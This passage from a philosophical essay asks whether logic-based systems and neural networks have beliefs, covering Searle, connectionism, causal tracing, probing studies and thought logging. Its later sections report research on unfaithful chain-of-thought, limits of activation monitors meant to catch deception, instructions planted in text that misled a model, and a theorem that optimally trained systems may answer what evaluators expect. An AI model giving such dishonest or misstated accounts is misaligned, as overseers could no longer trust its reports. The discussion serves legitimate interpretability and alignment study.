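| Interpretational (Donald Davidson, Dennett) | behaviour that makes sense if one believes that the door is open | It has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. |

The representational theory is the most favourable to logicism. Fodor requires that the states can be true or false, that they have causal powers, and that everyday generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a language agent's language of thought is English. By the same reasoning, the language of thought of Nilsson's robot would be the predicate calculus. Its formulas meet Fodor's first condition if they have content, and the second because they set off the sprayer.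 The third is harder to meet, because everyday psychology includes generalisations about changing one's mind, hoping and being disappointed, and few of them apply to a robot that only paints boxes. Even fewer apply to a database that only answers questions, since it has nothing that resembles a desire.

Narrow dispositional theories define belief without mentioning formulas. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. The hard-wired paint sprayer might then have a belief about the blue thing in front of it without storing anything. Formulas can still matter indirectly, because they give Nilsson's robot more dispositions than the sprayer has.

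Another view, psychofunctionalism, defines belief by its role in our best scientific theory of the human mind. If people mostly recall familiar facts directly or judge by resemblance, as some experiments on semantic memory suggest, then a system that works by chaining through formulas probably has no beliefs in this sense. Critics call the view chauvinistic because it would deny beliefs to any creature whose mind was organised very differently from ours.

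Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to deal with puppets. A marionette can behave as if it had beliefs, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They suggest that nothing controlled in this way has beliefs of its own. In Searle's room, each symbol goes out because the person inside believes that the rules require it. If this makes the room a kind of puppet, it has no beliefs, but a computer running the same program has no puppeteer and might still have some. Step 4 would then be false for a reason unrelated to the systems reply.

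### Understanding without consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion as the claim that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support adding consciousness to the conclusion, and understanding and consciousness may not always occur together. A program might create understanding without consciousness, and a robot might be as conscious as a dog, with a dog's beliefs and desires, without understanding any language. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing the claim that syntax cannot produce semantics with the claim that syntax cannot produce consciousness of semantics.

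Searle's evidence that he understands no Chinese is that this seems quite obvious to him. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Searle might understand it unconsciously. It is hard to believe that our clerk unconsciously understands the cards, but we don't have to rely on how things seem to the clerk. Shown a canary, a robin and a telephone, the clerk can't tell which of them G2 applies to. So we don't need to mention consciousness to deny that the clerk understands the cards.

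McCarthy found the concept of understanding difficult, but suggested that it should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions. On this account, a system with the six formulas has a slight understanding of Tweety, if it knows anything at all. It can deduce that Tweety breathes, but not that Tweety would suffer in a sealed jar. Adding formulas increases its understanding. Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as his own does of French and German, but insists that the computer has none.

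Whether a system can have beliefs may depend on whether it can have conscious experiences. Searle seems to hold that states with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, and other philosophers, such as Terry Horgan and Declan Smithies, also tie such states to experience. On Schwitzgebel's theory, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, which might include surprise at finding that it is false. This would explain why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat has beliefs, although it has a state that varies with the temperature and guides what it does.

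Most theories of belief do not require experience. A forecaster who is fast asleep still believes that it will rain tomorrow, so a belief can exist without an accompanying experience. Belief might still require the capacity for experience, which the forecaster keeps while asleep. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discussing a similar requirement for wellbeing, point out that a being might have this capacity all its life and never use it. If experience is what matters, it would be odd for an unused capacity to make the difference.

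They also object that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. And they doubt that Schwitzgebel's theory explains anything a theory that leaves out conscious experience could not, since dispositions to reason in certain ways already distinguish a believer from someone who merely behaves like one.

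Searle could reply that we ascribe beliefs to the aliens because we assume that something like our own inner life lies behind their behaviour. He agrees that we would ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like us, but holds that we would stop doing so if we learned that it was only running a program. The aliens count against the requirement only if we would still ascribe beliefs to them after learning that they had no experiences. People will probably disagree about that, as they do about the Chinese room.

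Even if belief requires consciousness, a logic-based system might still have beliefs. On some theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Moore's logic lets a system store LP, meaning "I believe P". McCarthy also treated awareness as belief in certain sentences, and described levels of self-consciousness. At the second level, a system has a symbol *I* for itself as a thing with a location, and at the fourth it can apply "believes", "wants" and "can" to *I*. Such formulas are easy to write, but few people would accept that adding them to a database makes it conscious. This is a reason to doubt either those theories of consciousness or the assumption that storing such formulas is the kind of self-representation they require.

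## Can the beliefs of a neural network be written as logical propositions?

In a logic-based system the formulas are easy to find, because a designer wrote them or an inference engine derived them. We only have to argue about what they mean and whether having them amounts to belief. With a neural network, we first have to work out which formulas to attribute to it. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the units that feed into it, and each connection has a weight that fixes how much one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good enough. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next word of a text, may output the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but it does not contain the string In(eiffel, paris). We can get that formula only by interpreting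 the network.

### Sixteen facts in seventy numbers

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that if human memory works like certain networks, people have no beliefs. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items that have content and act as causes one at a time, an assumption the paper calls propositional modularity. For example, someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one did. Semantic networks and stores of logical formulas fit this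 assumption, because a program can delete one proposition and trace which ones it used.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that does not fit it. Network A has sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each proposition enters as sixteen digits, the first eight for the animal and the rest for the property:

| Proposition | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
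| Dogs have fur. | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur. | 11001100 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills. | 11001100 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs. (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | 1 (true) |

Ramsey and colleagues trained a neural network, Network A, on sixteen propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false. The network stores all this information in about seventy weights and biases, many of which contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of "dogs have fur" on a given occasion.

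Network B learned the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus "fish have eggs". Adding this fact to a knowledge base would take one more formula, but the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no single difference encoded the new fact. Indefinitely many other networks could also answer that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that we could describe in terms of weights. Yet we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that lets us make predictions about them.

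Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if such networks give the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They took no position on whether such networks do give the best account.

### Can a scattered belief do anything?

One argument holds that because no separate part of a neural network represents a given proposition, the network's representation of that proposition has no effects. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds this inference unsupported, since a representation spread over many weights can still have effects. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with its own effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no special status in biochemistry. Egan also cites a small network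 by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is spread across the network. A person could therefore lose one belief even if it was not stored in one place.

The case of Clouseau is harder because we also need to say which belief was at work. Egan suggests that the current activations could account for a belief in use, and the weights and learning history for beliefs a person merely has. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a similar idea, identifying a belief with a pattern of activation, such as the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 that Network A's four hidden units take when it receives "dogs have fur". They objected that the pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but nobody can separate it from the network's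 other dispositions, so we can't say that one was active while another was idle.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon concede that a network might encode propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed, just as a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory and still store it as a separate item. They admit that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that their networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, because they pass signals in one direction only. The argument may therefore not apply to a network that could model a mind.

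Researchers have since looked for separate encodings in much larger networks. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, a language model, by a method called causal tracing, which Chalmers describes:

1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris".
2. They corrupted the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", and it stopped answering "Paris".
3. They restored the original activations in one place at a time, to see where this brought the answer back.

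Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By adjusting that layer's weights, the researchers could make the model answer "Rome" instead, and it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This looks much like changing one belief.

But the edit works better in one direction than the other. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not supply "the Eiffel Tower". With the formula In(eiffel, rome), a program could answer both "where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "what is in Rome?" by unification. The edit therefore seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is, perhaps how the model continues phrases about the tower. Forgetting, in this sense, can be fairly local in a large network, so Ramsey and colleagues were too pessimistic about finding separable parts, but it doesn't follow that those parts correspond to propositions.

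### Thought logging

Chalmers treats the interpretation of networks in terms of propositional attitudes as its own research programme, which he calls propositional interpretability. The idea descends from David Lewis's 1974 problem of "radical interpretation", the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has ever had all these facts about a person, but engineers can inspect every weight and activation in a network, so the problem is a practical one for AI systems.

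The central challenge that Chalmers sets is to build a thought logger, a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system, with facts about its environment where necessary, and lists its attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program, after Chalmers's own example, might have these entries. The right-hand column adds formulas:

| Entry | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
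| Goal | The program wins the game. | Win(program) |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | If it moves its queen to f8, it will win. | Move(queen, f8) → Win(program) |
| Goal | It moves its queen to f8. | Move(queen, f8) |
| Action | The queen goes to f8. | |

The formulas record the contents of the attitudes but not the attitudes themselves, which need a separate column. The second formula is also slightly inaccurate. The arrow means "not P, or Q", so a program that was almost certain it would not move its queen would have a high credence in the formula, no matter how bad it thought the move was.

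A complete log is impossible, since a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. This is the old problem of implicit belief, and the obvious remedy is still to list fewer attitudes. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, which a network's activations would encode, and omitting the standing ones, which its weights would encode. A better log would also give the system's reasons by linking each entry to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Doyle's truth maintenance system recorded such links as it ran, but the thought logger would have to discover them.

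A list of the concepts active in a neural network would not be enough to identify its beliefs. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network, a sparse auto-encoder, to re-describe the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The auto-encoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at any time. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. Slightly under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. If the units for *kill* and *humans* are both active, though, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the model wants, believes or is only supposing for the sake of argument.

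### Why no inner sentences are needed

A log of a system's attitudes consists of sentences, but Chalmers does not assume that the system itself contains sentences. On his view, attitudes explain what a system does, and a network can have them even if its design gives no special role to beliefs and desires. People may be systems of this kind too, and we would still explain each other's behavior by what we believe and want.

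Fodor thought that a belief must have parts, as a sentence does. Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes with other kinds of content. A mouse's brain may contain something like a map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate although nothing in it resembles a subject or a predicate. We could describe its content as the set of possible worlds in which the surroundings match the map. Generalized attitudes also don't have to be mental states, so a researcher can log a system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

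This fits the content claim well, since a formula can state what a system represents even if nobody ever finds that formula inside it. It weakens the logicist reading of the possession claim, because having formulas is no longer what makes a system a believer. It also brings back Newell's idea that an observer may credit a system with knowledge without finding any structure that is that knowledge. Unlike Newell, Chalmers wants evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour.

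The main methods for reading propositions out of networks differ in whether they rely on the causes of a pattern of activity or on its effects. Probing, the most popular method, starts with causes, while causal tracing relies on effects.

### The key, the chest and the Othello board

A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise, from a network's activations alone, whether something is the case. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used probes in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) to find out whether language models keep track of a situation while reading about it. Some of their texts came from a small game world, where the relevant propositions included contains(chest, key). Others described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions that changed the contents. For the beakers, the method went roughly like this:

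1. Write each possible state of a beaker as an English phrase giving an amount and a colour, and let a language model turn the phrase into numbers.
2. Take the network's activations, after it has processed the whole text, at the eight word-pieces that first described that beaker, and average them.
3. Train a classifier to pick, from all the possible states, the one that matches the beaker's final contents. Only one can be true.

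If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about the situation that results from the instructions, not just about the words at the start. The formulas come from the researchers, who supplied the propositions, wrote them in English and knew which were true.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the state of the board. They then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that were themselves small neural networks misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of squares, while simple probes, which only add up weighted activations, misclassified about 20 per cent. Later that year Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the gap by showing that simple probes did very well when trained to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or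 to the opponent. What the network represented was therefore closer to Mine(e4) than to Black(e4). As with "he himself", the right proposition depended on a point of view, which Black(e4) leaves out.

Activations can carry information that the network never uses. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that a test based on language models' predictions gave different results from the probes, which suggested that the models were either not capturing the state of the world or not using it. The Othello researchers tested whether their network used the information by changing its activations so that the probe read a white piece on e4 instead of a black one. The network then made moves that suited a white piece. Because the representation had the right effects as well as the right causes, this study gives the strongest reason of all the probing studies for saying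 that a network represents a proposition.

### Who lives in Italy?

Training a separate probe for every proposition is a slow way to log a model's beliefs. In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt instead composed propositions from parts, as predicate calculus does. Given a text about several people and where they live, one probe picks out names, such as Greg, and another picks out countries, such as Italy. A third, the binding probe, determines which name goes with which country. It relies on an earlier discovery that when a model connects two items, their activations share values in a "binding subspace", a small set of directions among the thousands in which activations can vary. If the binding probe matches Greg with Italy, the method produces the proposition LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

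The probes still recovered the correct content of the text in some cases where the model answered incorrectly, for example because an instruction planted in the text had misled it. This suggests that a formula decoded from the model's internal activations can be a better record of what the model took in than its answers are. However, the researchers had to choose the predicates beforehand, so the method could not have produced OwesMoney(Greg, Laura) if they had not included a predicate for owing money.

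*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea of binding. It describes a subspace that links things to their attributes and keeps its overall structure when the researchers shuffle the text. This subspace could help show, for instance, that a model has correctly recorded a particular chief executive as female, against the stereotype. But the subspace's position varies between texts, so a logger would have to locate it again for each one.

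Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested a proposal for monitoring models through a "workspace". This is a small part of a model's activity, holding 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, that researchers can translate directly into words. A monitor would watch it for signs of, say, deception. But two very different thoughts, that the model is out to trick its user and that the user is out to trick the model, would involve the same concepts. In logic the order of the names makes the difference:

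Deceives(model, user)

Deceives(user, model)

Dawlah and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3 sentences in which one person did something to another, varying the grammar and word order so that neither would give the roles away. They trained simple probes to identify who had done what to whom, and tested each probe on pairs of people absent from its training data. Probes on a model's full activity were almost perfectly accurate, but probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random part of the activity of the same size. Pushing the activity along a "doer" direction in the workspace changed whom two of the models named when asked, but did not change the underlying assignment of roles any more than control pushes did. Deleting the most active part of the workspace specifically damaged role assignment in only one model.

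These models do represent relational propositions, then, but not in the workspace, the part of their activity that is easiest to read. A log of the workspace would record the predicates and the names, but not which name fills which argument place.

### Do the answers hang together?

Even if we could read a network's internal states perfectly, they might not be beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposes that something with beliefs should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. It also tests whether changing one belief changes the others it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. The models of the time had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, though the right updating methods could make them much more consistent. The Eiffel Tower edit had similarly mixed results, since it changed the model's travel advice but not its answers to questions about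 Rome.

People fail such tests too, as Ruth did over her spare key. Chalmers argues that wrong answers don't show a lack of belief. If a model gives the same wrong answer however we put the question, it has a false belief. If its answer varies with the wording, it may be a case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where there is no definite fact about whether someone believes something. Chalmers thinks current systems have plenty of both. On this account, some entries in a log would be indeterminate, and writing them as formulas would make them look more definite than they are, because a formula is either in the store or not.

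Another test is whether models correctly report other people's beliefs. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some had roughly this form: "I believe that P. Do I believe that P?" The answer is yes whether or not P is true, just as Believes(user, P) is consistent with ¬P. GPT-4o answered 98.2 per cent of such questions correctly when P was true, but 64.4 per cent when P was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4. The newer models in the study correctly answered 95 per cent of questions about false beliefs attributed to somebody else, but 62.6 per cent of those about the user's own.

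That gap makes it unlikely that the models lacked the idea of a false belief. Perhaps training them to correct users' mistakes led them to dispute P instead of reporting the user's belief. Both named models are well behind those of late 2026, so we can't tell from the figures how current systems would do.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes in a piece of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the bare model, but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. This suggests that the log should record the beliefs of the larger system. In the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, the file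 of English sentences already serves as part of the log. The file acts as a knowledge base, and a neural network takes the place of the inference engine.

### Why not just ask?

The easiest thought log to get would be the system's own account. Many language models now write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, sometimes including goals and probabilities. But Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer. It may also leave out a lot.

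Could developers train a model to report its beliefs honestly? The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make it mathematically precise. They represent beliefs without any sentences, by a causal influence diagram. This is a set of variables with arrows for causal influence and with probabilities attached. Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. In simplified form, the diagram looks like this:

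```
                  question --------+
                                   v
sunshine ---> measurements ---> answer ---> reward
                   |                          ^
                   +---> evaluator's guess ---+
```

The system can infer something about sunshine, which the report does not mention, because sunshine affects the temperature. One diagram describes the world as it is, and a second represents the system's beliefs. The second diagram has the same variables, but its arrows and probabilities may be wrong. The system's answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own diagram makes most probable. A football referee who wrongly rules a player offside because he believes a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful.

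This format can express partial knowledge, because the probabilities also cover combinations such as "sunny or windy". But converting it into a list of formulas loses information. Suppose the system is certain that exactly one of three suspects is guilty and thinks each is equally likely to be. Asked about each in turn, it answers "not guilty" three times, since each is probably innocent. Written as formulas, these answers contradict its certainty that one of the three is guilty, although its probabilities are coherent.

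When a system is trained by rewarding its answers, the evaluator, who may be a person, can reward only answers that seem true to them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest. It gives the answer the evaluator expects, because that answer earns the reward.

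The other result, which gives the paper its title, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose that an engineer rewards a system for judging whether pieces of code are correct, and all the training examples are ones that the engineer can judge. Two goals now earn exactly the same rewards:

1. Say whether the code is correct.
2. Say what the engineer would think.

A system with the second goal gets a perfect score in training. Later it meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and it answers "correct", even though "incorrect" is far more probable according to its own model of the world. Training did not distinguish it from an honest system, so a training method that might produce any system with optimal training performance might produce this one.

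The conclusion is hard to avoid given the assumptions, but it is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It covers only training methods that do not favour some systems over others when all perform optimally in training, so it does not apply to a method known to favour the honest ones. It also does not cover feedback based on the network's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying.

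Other assumptions of the theorem matter more for whether beliefs can be written down, and they make its systems easier to question than real networks will be. The theorem assumes that the system and its developers use the same variables, so every question has a definite meaning for both. This rules out cases like Othello, where the network's categories differed from the researchers'. It allows questions only about the value of a single variable. It also assumes that the system makes the best possible use of its model, which brings back a form of logical omniscience.

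Looking inside the network does not entirely remove the difficulty. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose truth they already know, which are easy to get for an Othello board but hard to get almost everywhere else. A probe that separates true from false among statements people can check might have found what the network takes to be true, or only what it expects people to say. As with the engineer and the code, the two would differ only on statements that nobody can check, which are the ones where we would most want to read the network's beliefs.
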